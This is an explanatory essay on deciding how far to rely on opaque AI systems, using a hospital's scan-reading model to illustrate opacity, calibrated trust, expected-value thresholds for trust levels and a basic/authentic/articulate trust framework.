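# Setting a trust level for opaque AI systems

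## Opaque systems, trust and trustworthiness

An opaque AI system, or black box, is one whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose way of turning one into the other they cannot follow. Most modern AI comes from machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit example data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, and many of the resulting systems are opaque. People still use them to read medical images, score loan applications and write software, so they have to decide how much to rely on systems they cannot inspect. They can ignore the output, act on it without checking, or do something in between. A *trust level* is the degree of reliance that someone grants to one system, for one task, under stated conditions.

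A vendor might offer a hospital a model that marks each scan as normal or as needing review. The radiologists can see the scan and the mark, but nobody, including the vendor's engineers, can trace how the model got from one to the other. The hospital could have radiologists read every scan as before and treat the mark as a second opinion. It could use the marks to decide which scans they read first. Or it could let a "normal" mark close the case, so that no radiologist ever looks at that scan. These arrangements use the same software but differ in trust level, and therefore in how much harm a wrong mark can do.

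### What makes a system opaque

*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity in spam filters, credit scoring and similar classifiers. Companies and states deliberately keep some algorithms secret. Other algorithms are open to view, but most people lack the training to read them. Machine-learning algorithms also have characteristics, tied to the scale at which they become useful, that make them hard for anyone to follow.

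According to Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence*, better regulation and education can reduce the opacity that comes from secrecy or lack of expertise, but complexity is inherent to machine learning. One of their examples is AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, whose developers could not explain its moves against human champions. In the hospital's case, a purchase contract could oblige the vendor to disclose its training data and test results, and a hospital specialist could study them. Neither step would let anyone trace how the model gets from a scan to a mark. It is still worth finding out which kind of opacity is involved, since a vendor has an obvious motive to present a trade secret as an unavoidable feature of the technology.

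An AI system can be opaque in two ways, even to experts with full access to it. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, take this distinction from the researcher Anders Søgaard. *Training opacity* means that experts cannot say how the training data produced the model's parameters, the numbers that are set during training and determine the model's behaviour. It arises because learning algorithms are highly sensitive to tiny changes in the data, including the order of the examples. *Inference opacity* means that experts cannot say why the model turns a given input into a given output, because a model with millions of parameters far exceeds what a person can hold in short-term memory.

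People can understand how a model was trained without understanding why it produced a particular output. Imagine a model that adds up millions of weights, each a simple count from past records. A statistician could explain where any single weight came from, but nobody could take in the reasons behind a particular total.

For the hospital, training opacity matters most when the vendor retrains the model on new scans. No one can work out from the new data what the model will do differently, so the old test results may no longer apply. Inference opacity matters when a radiologist sees a shadow on a scan that the model marked normal. The radiologist cannot find out what in the image led the model to mark it normal, and so has no rational way to settle the disagreement. Hatherley and colleagues, following Maya Krishnan, list this as the reconciliation problem. There is a separate dispute about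 whether this problem should cap the trust level.

Human minds are also often opaque to one another, according to a post on the blog Crooked Timber (2026). The post uses a definition paraphrased from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, in which a process is opaque if the person who has to decide cannot survey its steps in time. A radiologist may be unable to reconstruct how she spotted a tumour, but the hospital relies on her because of her training and record. On this view, opacity depends partly on how much time is available. An analysis of an AI model that takes a month might satisfy a researcher but would be useless to a patient in the emergency room.

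### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's or institution's willingness to depend on a system when its failure could harm them. Reliance is using the system's output or letting it act, whatever the user's attitude. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the system, and of those who run it, that make dependence on it deserved.

The distinction between trust and reliance owes much to research on older kinds of automation. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. In this account, beliefs about the automation shape the attitude, and the attitude shapes an intention to rely on the automation, which leads to reliance only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a controller and mean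 to use it, but lack the time to switch it on. People can also rely on a system they distrust, as a radiologist does when hospital procedure sends scans the model labels "normal" straight to the archive. Usage figures are therefore weak evidence that people trust a system, and weaker evidence that it deserves their trust.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines trust more precisely, as trust in a model to keep a particular *contract*. A contract is an explicit or implicit commitment about the model's behaviour, such as giving correct answers on a certain kind of input or not discriminating by race. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping that contract. A person trusts the model to keep it if they believe the model is capable of doing so and accept being vulnerable to what the model does. Trust therefore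 requires the person to perceive some risk, so an experiment that asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task, where a wrong answer has no consequences for them, measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

Contracts can be narrower than they first appear. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that does no better overall than a coin toss. A loan officer can still trust it on some cases if an explanation reveals that it does better on some groups of applicants than on others. The officer can then disregard it on the rest, even though the explanation hasn't changed the model's accuracy.

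A case from US hospitals shows the danger of leaving the contract vague. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (Starke, Gille and colleagues, 2025) describes software from the company Optum that hospital centres used to manage the care of more than 200 million patients and to direct extra help to the most vulnerable. Hospitals trusted the software to rank patients by need, but it ranked them by expected spending because it used the cost of care as a stand-in for need. It gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick White patients, although race was not among its inputs.

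Starke and colleagues, a panel of 18 experts, think that accounts of trust between two individuals fit such a case badly. They also look at the institutions, asking whether the developers are open about their design choices and whether health systems introduce the software to help patients or to cut costs. Jacovi and colleagues define trust in AI more narrowly and count trust in a developer as trust between people. The wider usage suits the hospital better because the hospital depends on the vendor to report faults and announce updates, which no property of the model can guarantee.

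Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can trust a machine. *Caveat usor* (2023) distinguishes "trust enthusiasts", who hold that people can and should trust AI once it is trustworthy, from "trust sceptics", who regard trust as a relation between persons and allow only reliance on machines. Sceptics argue partly that a friend who fails someone betrays them, but a stool that collapses does not. Al takes a sceptical line in *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, arguing that trust has a specific function which is absent from dealings with AI. Jacovi and colleagues prefer to speak of trust because people attribute intentions to AI models, though a sceptic could agree that people do this and call it a mistake. Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026) extend the word to artefacts by analogy and treat trustworthiness as a property of a whole network in which people still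 play a fundamental part. Ferrario (2025) found it "somewhat disheartening" that the debate was still running at the end of 2025. The hospital can probably proceed without settling it, because a sceptic may read "trust level" as "reliance level" and the same decisions about tasks, evidence and checks remain. The minimal definition that Starke's panel agreed on, giving an AI system discretionary power over a specific health care task, also works fairly well as a definition of reliance.

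### Calibrated trust

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust and leads to misuse, while trust that falls short of them is distrust and leads to disuse. In one of their examples of overtrust, pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 failed to take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. In another, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse occurred in paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and undermined the potential benefits. In the hospital, overtrust could leave a tumour unread, and distrust could keep radiologists rereading scans that the model had sorted correctly while other patients wait.

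Trust that matches a system's capability on average can still be misjudged in particular cases, so Lee and See add two further measures. *Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in performance barely changes the user's trust. *Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the system and to its condition at a particular time. A radiologist with highly specific trust might rely on the model for adults' scans but not for children's, and rely on it less in the week after the hospital replaces a scanner. Jacovi and colleagues quote Robert Hoffman making the same point about a word processor, which he trusts with simple documents but expects to crash on long ones.

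This is why it makes sense to judge trust in degrees and for a *target task*, the specific job at issue. Lee and See describe reliance as either on or off, but they say they do so to keep the discussion tractable and that real reliance is often more graded.

Jacovi and colleagues add a causal condition, calling trust *warranted* only if the model's trustworthiness produces it. Suppose users trust a model because its interface looks polished. Their trust may be harmless, since a developer with a large budget may well produce both a good interface and a good model. But it is unwarranted, because it would not change if someone degraded the model and left the interface alone. Researchers can therefore test whether trust is warranted by measuring how much people trust the model, making the model worse or better, and measuring again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was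 warranted. Distrust can be warranted in the same way, and warranted distrust is useful because a radiologist who knows where the model fails can still use it elsewhere.

Jacovi and colleagues note that their term "warranted trust" means roughly what other researchers call "calibrated" trust. However, trust can be calibrated without being warranted, because it may match a system's capability by luck. In the hospital's case, the vendor's next update could end that match. For trust to stay calibrated, the people who depend on the model need some way to find out how well it is performing.

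### Four things that scales grade

Published scales for AI systems grade at least four different quantities. Many of these scales use the word "level", so readers easily confuse one with another.

| Scale | What it grades | What could change the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tier | How much harm a use of AI could do | Putting the same model to a different use |
| Autonomy level | How much the system does without a person | Adding or removing a human step |
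| Assurance level | How strong the evidence behind a claim about the system is | New tests or an independent review |
| Trustworthiness level | How well the system, with its safeguards, meets stated requirements | A better model, better safeguards or different requirements |

Starke and colleagues describe a real product similar to the hospital's. It sorts chest X-rays into normal and possibly abnormal. It writes the reports for the normal group itself, with no radiologist following up, and forwards the others to physicians. In a test on about 10,000 chest X-rays from Finland, it flagged 99.8% of the abnormal scans (its sensitivity) and passed 36.4% of the normal scans as normal (its specificity). Starke and colleagues do not grade the product on any scale, but their description is enough to place it roughly on one.

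The risk is high, because a missed finding can be fatal. Autonomy is high for the scans that the system calls normal and low for the rest, which a physician still reads, so no single autonomy level describes the product well. Its trustworthiness depends on the requirement. In the test, it did extremely well at catching disease but much less well at sparing radiologists unnecessary work, since it sent on nearly two thirds of the normal scans. The evidence is respectable for Finland but weaker for a hospital elsewhere with different equipment and patients. Such a hospital would need to check whether it falls inside the product's *operating domain*, the conditions under which the system has been shown to work and is allowed to run.

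Now suppose the hospital has a radiologist read the "normal" scans too. Autonomy drops sharply, but the model and the Finnish evidence about its accuracy are unchanged. The trustworthiness level may even rise, because safeguards count toward it and the hospital has added one.

An assurance level rates the evidence for a claim about a system, but it can be misread as a rating of the system itself. A study in *Science*, for example, found that Optum's software underestimated the needs of Black patients. Better evidence for that finding would raise the claim's assurance level without improving the software. Conversely, claims about an excellent model would have a low assurance level if the model had hardly been tested. A risk tier describes how a model is used, so even a very good model can be in a high tier if its use is dangerous.

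Of the four, an autonomy level most resembles a trust level, so a buyer could easily mistake the vendor's grade for a recommendation. The autonomy level describes what the product does unaided, while the hospital sets the trust level by deciding how much of that to permit. The hospital may well buy the product and switch off its automatic reports.

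## How stakes and reliability fix a trust level

A hospital that has bought a scan-reading model can ignore its marks, check them, or use them to close cases without a check. Research on trust in sociology, economics and computer science offers a way to choose between these options by weighing the chance that the trusted party does what is expected against what the truster stands to gain and lose. The same comparison sets the thresholds for moving from one trust level to the next.

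### Degrees of trust and the decision to rely

The sociologist Diego Gambetta defined trust as "a particular level of the subjective probability" with which someone expects another party to perform an action. A subjective probability is a person's own estimate of how likely something is, so two people with different information can reasonably reach different estimates. In Gambetta's definition, the person must make the estimate before they can monitor the action, or without ever being able to monitor it, and the action must affect what the person does. A radiologist is in this position when deciding whether to reread a scan without knowing if the AI model's mark is correct.

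*Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) quotes Gambetta's explanation that a trustworthy person is one whose chance of behaving well is "high enough for us to consider engaging in some form of cooperation". The probability alone doesn't determine what is high enough. An estimate of 0.9 may be high enough to lend a neighbour a ladder but far too low to lend him one's savings.

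Castelfranchi and Falcone divide trust into an attitude, a decision and an act. The attitude is a set of beliefs about the other party, such as that it is competent and will do what the truster needs, and these beliefs vary in strength. The decision is whether to rely on that party, and the act is handing over the task. Only the decision is all-or-nothing, because the attitude is either strong enough to justify handing over the task or it isn't. For example, a radiologist's confidence in the model may rise from 0.90 to 0.95 over a year of use, but on any given day the radiologist either closes a case the model marks "normal" or leaves it open.

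A scale of trust levels splits that one decision into several. The hospital decides whether to look at the marks, then whether to act on them without a full reading, then whether to drop the remaining checks. Each decision is still yes or no and needs its own standard for "high enough".

### Trust as a bet

The sociologist James Coleman proposed a standard that depends on the stakes. His *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems* retells a story about the London merchant bank Hambros. A Norwegian shipowner telephoned on a Friday afternoon because an Amsterdam shipyard would not release his ship without £200,000 in cash. The manager of the bank's Norwegian department arranged the payment within minutes, without a contract. The manager stood to lose £200,000 of the bank's money if the shipowner failed to repay, and to gain future business if he repaid.

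Coleman treats this as a bet. Let *p* be the chance that the trusted party proves trustworthy, *G* the gain if it does and *L* the loss if it does not. The expected gain is *pG* and the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. Someone with no taste for or aversion to risk should therefore trust when

*p*/(1 − *p*) > *L*/*G*.

The left side is the odds that trust will pay off. Suppose the shipowner's future business was worth £2,000 to Hambros. The loss is then 100 times the gain, and the manager should lend only if *p* exceeds 100/101, or about 0.990. If the business was worth £20,000, the threshold drops to about 0.909, even though the shipowner is just as honest.

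The rule also covers bets in which the gain is larger than the loss. The psychologist Morton Deutsch used the word trust only for cases where the possible harm outweighs the possible benefit. Castelfranchi and Falcone call this restriction arbitrary because decisions with small risks need some trust too. Without the restriction, the rule can justify relying on something that is usually wrong. Suppose a model suggests old cases for a radiologist to compare with a new one, and the gain from a useful suggestion is ten times the loss from a useless one. The suggestions are then worth having once *p* passes 1/11.

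### A threshold for software agents

Marsh, in *Can We See It?*, recalls looking for a way to represent trust that computers could use, and being drawn to subjective probability. The scheme that Marsh published in 1994 lets a software agent decide whether to cooperate with another agent. It compares two quantities:

situational trust = utility × importance × general trust

cooperation threshold = perceived risk ÷ (perceived competence + general trust) × importance

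The agent cooperates if its situational trust is above the threshold. The right-hand column below contains invented values that show how the hospital might fill in the terms.

| Term | What it stands for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | What the agent expects to gain from the situation, from −1 to +1 | 0.8 |
| Importance | How much the situation matters to the agent, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| General trust | The agent's estimate of its partner from past dealings, from −1 to just under +1 | 0.9 |
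| Perceived risk | How risky the agent judges the situation to be, from 0 upwards | 0.6 |
| Perceived competence | How well the partner has done in similar situations | 0.9 |

Situational trust comes to 0.36, above the threshold of about 0.17, so the hospital would cooperate. The estimate of general trust depends on the agent's temperament. An optimist takes the highest value from its past dealings with the partner, a pessimist the lowest, and a realist the average.

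Importance multiplies both situational trust and the threshold, so raising it from 0.5 to 1 doubles both and leaves the decision unchanged. It affects the decision only when the partner is a stranger, because the agent then uses importance to guess at competence. A worse problem is that the agent can cooperate with a partner it strongly distrusts. If the partner has a competence of 0.5 and a general trust of −0.9, and the other values stay the same, situational trust falls to −0.36, but the threshold falls further, to −0.75. Marsh called this kind of result nonsensical and considered taking trust back out of the threshold. He was also unsure whether importance should raise or lower the threshold, because a task may matter so much that only a trusted partner will do, or be so urgent that almost any partner will.

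The scheme's separation of two questions has lasted. *And so, to Calculations*, a chapter in the same later book, describes them as how much trust someone has and how much they need in the situation. Coleman's rule answers both in terms that a hospital can check. The hospital can compare *p* with the model's record and state *L* and *G* in money or in harm to patients. By contrast, nobody could say what observation would show that a perceived risk of 0.6 should have been 0.4.

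### From one threshold to several levels

James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, finds two gaps in the version of the rule that Coleman published in 1990. The rule gives someone who declines to trust no other option, and it takes *p* as given. James fills the first gap with monitoring. An employer who does not trust a worker can pay to check on him, and a worker who might lose his wage is more likely to do the job. A scan classifier has no wage to lose and performs the same whether or not anyone is watching, so in the hospital checks help only by catching errors. Checks vary in strength, though, and each strength gives the hospital another option.

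Suppose the hospital is considering four arrangements. The payoffs below are invented, and the unit doesn't matter. The more the hospital relies on the model, the more of the radiologists' time a correct output saves, and the more likely a wrong output is to reach the patient.

| Arrangement | Output right | Output wrong | Expected value | Best choice when *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not used | 0 | 0 | 0 | below 0.60 |
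| Advice that a radiologist checks | +2 | −3 | 5*p* − 3 | 0.60 to 0.931 |
| Acts, with spot checks | +4 | −30 | 34*p* − 30 | 0.931 to 0.990 |
| Acts alone | +5 | −130 | 135*p* − 130 | above 0.990 |

Here *p* is the chance that an output is right. The expected value of advice is 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 3. Each arrangement's value is a straight line in *p*, and the riskier arrangements have lower values at *p* = 0 but steeper slopes. The best choice changes where two lines cross. Advice is better than not using the model above *p* = 0.60, where 5*p* − 3 = 0. Spot checks are better than advice above *p* = 27/29, or 0.931, where 34*p* − 30 = 5*p* − 3. Acting alone is better than spot checks above *p* = 100/101, or 0.990, where 135*p* − 130 = 34*p* − 30.

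Each crossing is Coleman's rule applied to the extra gain and extra loss of moving up one level. Going from advice to spot checks adds 2 to the gain and 27 to the loss, so the odds of a right output must exceed 13.5. Going from spot checks to letting the model act alone adds only 1 to the gain and 100 to the loss, so the odds must exceed 100. This is why the bands have such different widths. A model whose probability of a right output rises from 0.65 to 0.90 stays at the level of advice, while a rise from 0.985 to 0.991 is enough to move a model from spot checks to acting alone.

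Every loss might double while the gains stay the same if the hospital moved the model from routine screening to a ward where patients seldom get a second scan. The required odds would then double too, from 1.5, 13.5 and 100 to 3, 27 and 200, and the thresholds would rise to 0.75, 0.964 and 0.995. A model that is right 95% of the time would drop from acting with spot checks to giving advice.

| Arrangement, at *p* = 0.95 | Value with original losses | Value with doubled losses |
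|---|---|---|
| Advice that a radiologist checks | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Acts, with spot checks | 2.30 | 0.80 |
| Acts alone | −1.75 | −8.25 |

The model has not changed, and the hospital has learned nothing new about it. A vendor's claim that a product "qualifies" for a certain trust level is therefore incomplete unless the vendor also states the losses it assumed.

The number of useful levels also depends on the payoffs. Suppose the spot checks were so sparse that a wrong output under them caused a loss of 110 instead of 30. Spot checks would then not be the best choice at any value of *p*, so the hospital should move the model straight from advice to acting alone at about *p* = 0.977. The loss of 3 for advice assumes that radiologists actually check the marks. If they come to approve them without looking, the hospital takes on the risks of a model that acts alone while still paying for the radiologists'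 reviews.

Microsoft's LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings from their email, already worked this way in the 1990s. Horvitz describes in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* how it estimated the probability that a user reading a message wanted to make an appointment, then used that estimate to decide whether to do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar. Asking is less annoying than an unwanted calendar and less convenient than a wanted one, so it was the best choice between two probability thresholds. When the user was deep in another task, an unwanted interruption was more disruptive, so the probability had to be higher before LookOut acted. LookOut applied its thresholds to each message, whereas the hospital is setting one level for a whole task.

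### Which outputs, and whose losses

Before using the thresholds, the hospital has to say which outputs *p* describes. The chest X-ray product from the Finnish test flagged 99.8% of abnormal scans but labeled only 36.4% of normal scans "normal". At a clinic where half the scans are abnormal, it would label about 68% of all scans correctly, which on the payoffs above makes it suitable only for advice. But about 99.5% of its "normal" labels would be correct, so a clinic that relied only on those labels could let it act alone on them. If nine scans in ten were abnormal, 95.3% of the "normal" labels would be correct, and it would need spot checks.

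The result of Coleman's rule also depends on whose payoffs it includes. *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans* (Sagona, Dai et al., 2025) describes a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealthcare over an AI tool that denied elderly patients coverage for care they needed. The tool allegedly had an error rate of 90%, and the families suing say the company kept using it because only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If that is true, most of the wrong denials saved the insurer money, and patients bore the loss. Coleman's rule would approve the tool if it included only the insurer's payoffs.

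Doctors can err in the other direction. Sagona and colleagues report a legal argument that malpractice law discourages doctors from using AI for more than confirmation, because it protects those who follow the standard of care and exposes those who depart from it to liability. A doctor who would personally answer for a wrong output may choose a lower trust level than the patients' interests warrant, even with the same model and the same *p*. A hospital that wants its trust levels to serve patients has to include the patients' losses in the calculation, and probably has to arrange liability so that its staff weigh those same losses.

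### Comparing models by what they can achieve

Expected value can also be used to rank models. *U-Trustworthy Models* (Vashistha and Farahi, 2024) considers models that give each case a score, where the user acts on every case above some cutoff. A utility function assigns a value to each combination of decision and truth, such as treating a healthy patient or missing a sick one. For each utility function, every model has a maximum expected utility, which it reaches at its best cutoff. A model is *U-trustworthy* if no other model has a higher maximum for any utility function in a given class, U. For example, if U includes functions that count a missed tumour as ten times worse than a false alarm and others that count it as a hundred times worse, no other model can have a higher maximum under either.

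Vashistha and Farahi prove that a model qualifies as trustworthy if it ranks cases correctly from most to least likely to be positive, even if its scores aren't accurate probabilities. Many researchers instead require a trustworthy model to be calibrated, so that 80% of the cases it scores at 0.8 turn out positive. (This is a property of the model's scores, unlike calibrated trust, which describes the user.) In simulations with 400 data sets of 15,000 cases each, a calibrated model that they had built to rank badly earned less than a miscalibrated one that ranked correctly. In the extreme case, a model that gives every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless for deciding whom to treat because it doesn't distinguish between patients.

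They recommend choosing models by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. In a test predicting home ownership from US housing data, one type of model beat another on AUC (0.797 to 0.788) and on maximum utility (0.744 to 0.739), despite being less accurate at the default cutoff. The difference in utility is about as large as the stated uncertainty of 0.004, so the experiment adds little to the proof. The proof concerns perfect ranking, and when two models are imperfect, the one with the higher AUC can still do worse at the cutoff a hospital needs.

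The definition deliberately leaves out the person who trusts. It also covers only decisions between two options, and Vashistha and Farahi warn against applying it where users need accurate estimates of risk. Nobody knows the highest AUC that a real task allows, so it is hard to confirm that a model has reached it.

A more basic limit for setting trust levels is that the definition is relative. On a very hard task, the best possible model might be right only 55% of the time. It would be U-trustworthy, but on the payoffs above the hospital should still leave it switched off. A model that is right 99.5% of the time could act alone even if a slightly better one existed, which would mean it was not U-trustworthy.

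### Whether trust is a calculation

The economist Oliver Williamson thought "calculative trust" was a contradiction in terms. In his view, a banker who weighs probabilities against payoffs is managing risk, and calling this trust only makes it sound friendlier. He reserved the word for family, friends and lovers. Sceptics about trusting machines object for a different reason. The philosopher Karen Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, holds that people can only trust things that have wills. Marsh also now doubts that trust is a probability and prefers to place it on a continuum.

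These objections don't change the thresholds. Williamson wanted to keep the arithmetic and drop the word "trust", and the sceptics still allow reliance on machines, which is all that a trust level permits. Sagona and colleagues similarly think that trust in medical AI depends on predictable results, not on motives. The order of the levels also fits the ordinary idea of trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who trust can reduce their risk by monitoring, but that beyond some point more monitoring means less trust. The hospital's scale likewise has fewer checks at higher levels.

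Castelfranchi and Falcone agree with Williamson that the word "trust" would be redundant if trust were only a probability, but their main objection is more practical. They argue that a bare number leaves out the beliefs behind it, and that these beliefs affect what people should do. In their model, the degree of trust is the product of three factors: how sure the truster is that the other party will have the opportunity to do the task, that it has the ability, and that it will do it. Multiplying them assumes they are independent, which is doubtful when, for example, a clinic has both a poor scanner and an unusual patient population.

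Even so, the breakdown is useful for deciding how to divide or improve a task, while *p* alone is enough only to choose a level for the task as it stands. At two hypothetical hospitals, the model always runs when needed and is right 95% of the time. In the first, nearly all the images are usable, and the model misreads about 4.5% of them. In the second, the model reads 99.5% of usable images correctly, but an old scanner spoils 4.5% of the images. Based on *p* alone, both hospitals should let the model act with spot checks. The second can do better by sending spoiled images to a radiologist and letting the model act alone on the rest, where its *p* is 0.995. The first can't do this and needs a better model.

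### Unknown probabilities and losses

A hospital rarely knows *p* precisely, and it may have no idea how to quantify the harm of a missed tumour. Coleman concedes that *p* is often the least known of the three quantities, and the gain may be vague too. In another of his examples, a farmer spends an afternoon baling hay for a neighbour he has never met. The farmer knows what he loses by giving up the afternoon, but not what help he may one day want in return.

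To make the decision, the hospital only has to know which two thresholds *p* lies between. If its tests put *p* somewhere between 0.70 and 0.90, it should use the system for advice, and narrowing the range would not change that. A range from 0.92 to 0.96 straddles a threshold, so more testing could change the decision. Coleman similarly describes the purpose of information as moving the estimate well away from the point where the decision could go either way. Castelfranchi and Falcone add a stopping rule, which is to gather evidence until the next piece would take more resources than it is worth to the decision.

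When doubt about *p* remains, caution is the better choice under these payoffs. Suppose the hospital lets the model act alone because it believes that *p* is 0.995, when the true figure is 0.95. It loses 1.75 per scan on average, where spot checks would have earned 2.30. If it instead keeps spot checks on a model that is right 99.5% of the time, it gives up only about 0.5 per scan, and even with a perfect model it would give up just 1. Wrongly trusting the model does more damage because losses grow much faster than gains from one trust level to the next, as they do in many dangerous uses.

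LookOut let its users type in thresholds directly, but Horvitz points out that any such threshold implies a set of utilities, whether or not anyone has thought about them. A hospital committee that doesn't want to put a number on its losses can therefore work backwards from a threshold. If it proposes to let the model act alone at *p* = 0.98, it is treating the extra loss from a wrong output as 49 times the extra gain from a right one. Members who could never agree on how bad a missed tumour is may still agree that 49 is too low. They need only the ratio, since multiplying every gain and loss by ten leaves the thresholds unchanged.

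Some losses may be so large, or so hard to bound, that the committee doesn't trust any ratio. Castelfranchi and Falcone handle this with a threshold of "acceptable damage", which rules out any option whose worst outcome exceeds it, however unlikely that outcome and however large the possible gain. If the hospital set this limit at 100, the model could never act alone, since a wrong output would then mean a loss of 130. This rule departs from expected value. With a model that is right 99.99% of the time, the hospital would give up about 1 unit per scan, which may be worth it if nobody can say how bad the worst error would be.

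## A framework of basic, authentic and articulate trust

Coleman's rule needs a value for *p*, and a hospital choosing a new model may have little more than a brochure and some conflicting reviews to estimate it from. *Survey of Trustworthy AI* (Wu, Lib and Bouvry, 2023) starts instead from the qualities a user might want in an AI system. It lists ten and uses them to support three levels of trust: basic, authentic and articulate. The names come from a theory of trust between people and fit software awkwardly.

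### Trust as a meta-decision

Wu and colleagues are interested in strategic decisions, where people have more information than they can process and some of it conflicts. Before deciding anything, people have to choose which information to use and which to discard. The survey's subtitle, *A Meta Decision of AI*, refers to this earlier choice.

Suppose a radiologist has to decide whether to call a patient back. The model has marked the scan normal, but the radiologist sees a faint shadow, and the referral letter mentions weight loss. Whether to call the patient back is the ordinary decision. The meta-decision is whether the model's mark should count as evidence and, if so, whether it can outweigh the shadow. Hospitals would normally make the meta-decision in advance. If any doubt overrides the mark, the patient is called back, but if a "normal" mark closes the case, no radiologist looks at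 the scan and the shadow is missed.

Opacity makes the meta-decision harder. A blood test report lists its measurements, so a doctor can ignore one that looks wrong and keep the others, but the radiologist has to accept or reject the model's mark as a whole. Wu and colleagues conclude that trusting an opaque system involves deciding on a level of trustworthy AI.

### Flores and Solomon's kinds of trust

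The levels come from Fernando Flores, a chief executive, and Robert Solomon, a professor of business and philosophy, who wrote about trust in business, politics and marriage. Their essay *Creating Trust* (1998) describes trust as an emotional practice for which people are responsible, and distinguishes between simple, basic, blind and authentic trust. The same four kinds appear in their 2001 book. *Truth or Consequences*, an article by the law firm Arent Fox, summarises the book in some detail.

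*Basic trust* is a general expectation, formed in early childhood, that bad things will not happen. It is open-ended and fairly indiscriminate. A patient who lies down in a scanner without wondering whether it will hurt them shows basic trust.

*Simple trust* is unexamined trust that exists by default because nothing has aroused suspicion. A radiologist might trust the scan model this way after a few uneventful months. Shreve (2014) adds in *How can I trust?*, a review essay on the book, that simple trust can never be recovered once someone betrays it.

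*Blind trust* is a form of self-deception in which a person has evidence against the other party but refuses to look at it, like a radiologist who leaves reports of missed tumours unopened. Flores and Solomon's example is Othello, who trusts Iago blindly. They consider Othello's growing distrust of Desdemona equally blind. By their standard, a radiologist who dismisses every good test result makes the same mistake in reverse.

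*Authentic trust* is conditional. The person knows its limits, has considered the risks and has decided to trust anyway. In a sentence Shreve quotes from the book, it "incorporates the possibility of distrust and is inconceivable without it". A radiologist has something like authentic trust if she relies on the model for adults, knows that nobody has tested it on children, and would stop using it if its error rate rose.

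*Articulate trust* is trust whose terms people have spelled out. Wu and colleagues make it a separate level above authentic trust, but Flores and Solomon do not count it as a separate kind. Arent Fox's summary of their book says authentic trust is articulated by its nature, because both parties negotiate it and know their obligations. The endnotes to *Creating Trust* support this reading. One mentions "more articulate and authentic trust relationships", and another describes the philosopher George Santayana's "animal faith" as simple and inarticulate. For Flores and Solomon, then, being articulate separates authentic trust from simple trust.

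The survey keeps basic and authentic trust, makes articulate trust a separate level, and leaves out simple and blind trust. The omissions make sense in a framework for making decisions. Nobody decides to have simple trust, because thinking about it ends it, and a person who admits to trusting blindly has already started to look at the evidence.

Basic trust fits less well. For Flores and Solomon, it is the foundation of a person's whole outlook and varies little from one object to another, whereas a trust level applies to one system and one task. The lowest level of the survey's scale is therefore named after an attitude nearly opposite to a considered judgement about a product.

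### The ten dimensions

The survey's dimensions are explainability or transparency, fairness or diversity, generalizability, privacy, data governance, safety or robustness, accountability, reproducibility, reliability, and sustainability. The table turns each into a question for the hospital. The right-hand column gives a hypothetical allocation, based on the meanings of the three kinds of trust, to make the hospital's case concrete.

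| Dimension | Question for the hospital | Level in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | How often is a mark right, month after month? | Basic |
| Safety or robustness | Does a blurred or tilted scan cause a dangerous error? | Basic |
| Reproducibility | Does the same scan always get the same mark? | Basic |
| Privacy | Can anyone outside the hospital see patients' scans? | Basic |
| Generalizability | Does the model work on this hospital's machines and patients? | Authentic |
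| Fairness or diversity | Does it miss more disease in some groups than in others? | Authentic |
| Data governance | Where did the training scans come from, and who labelled them? | Authentic |
| Explainability or transparency | Can the vendor explain a mark, or at least document the model? | Articulate |
| Accountability | Who answers for a missed tumour? | Articulate |
| Sustainability | Can the hospital and vendor keep the system running at an acceptable cost in energy and money? | Articulate |

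Basic trust is the expectation that nothing bad will happen, so its dimensions concern failures and leaks. Authentic trust requires knowing where trust should stop, which depends on the patients, the machines and the training data. Articulate trust requires terms that people can state to each other. Sustainability fits none of these definitions well, but it is grouped with articulate trust because the hospital and the vendor would have to agree on what they are willing to keep paying for.

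### Placing the hospital model

The hospital starts with the meta-decision of whether a "normal" mark should be enough to close a case. The target task is therefore closing cases on that mark alone.

The hospital then checks the basic dimensions. Suppose it runs 2,000 archived scans through the model twice. The marks are identical both times, 99.5% of the "normal" marks are correct, and blurred images go to a radiologist instead of receiving a mark. The software runs on the hospital's own computers, so no scans leave the building. With these results, the model reaches the basic level.

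The hospital then checks the authentic dimensions. The training data are well documented, and the model does equally well for men and women and across ethnic groups. But when the hospital separates the results by machine, only 92% of the "normal" marks on scans from portable machines are correct. This barely affected the overall figure because few of the 2,000 scans came from portable machines. The model fails on generalizability, so it stays at the basic level.

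The hospital could wait for a better model, or it could narrow the task to scans from its fixed machines, on which the model does well, and send the rest to radiologists. The same software would then be at the basic level for all scans and at the authentic level for scans from fixed machines. This fits Flores and Solomon's account of authentic trust, which depends on knowing the conditions under which trust is deserved.

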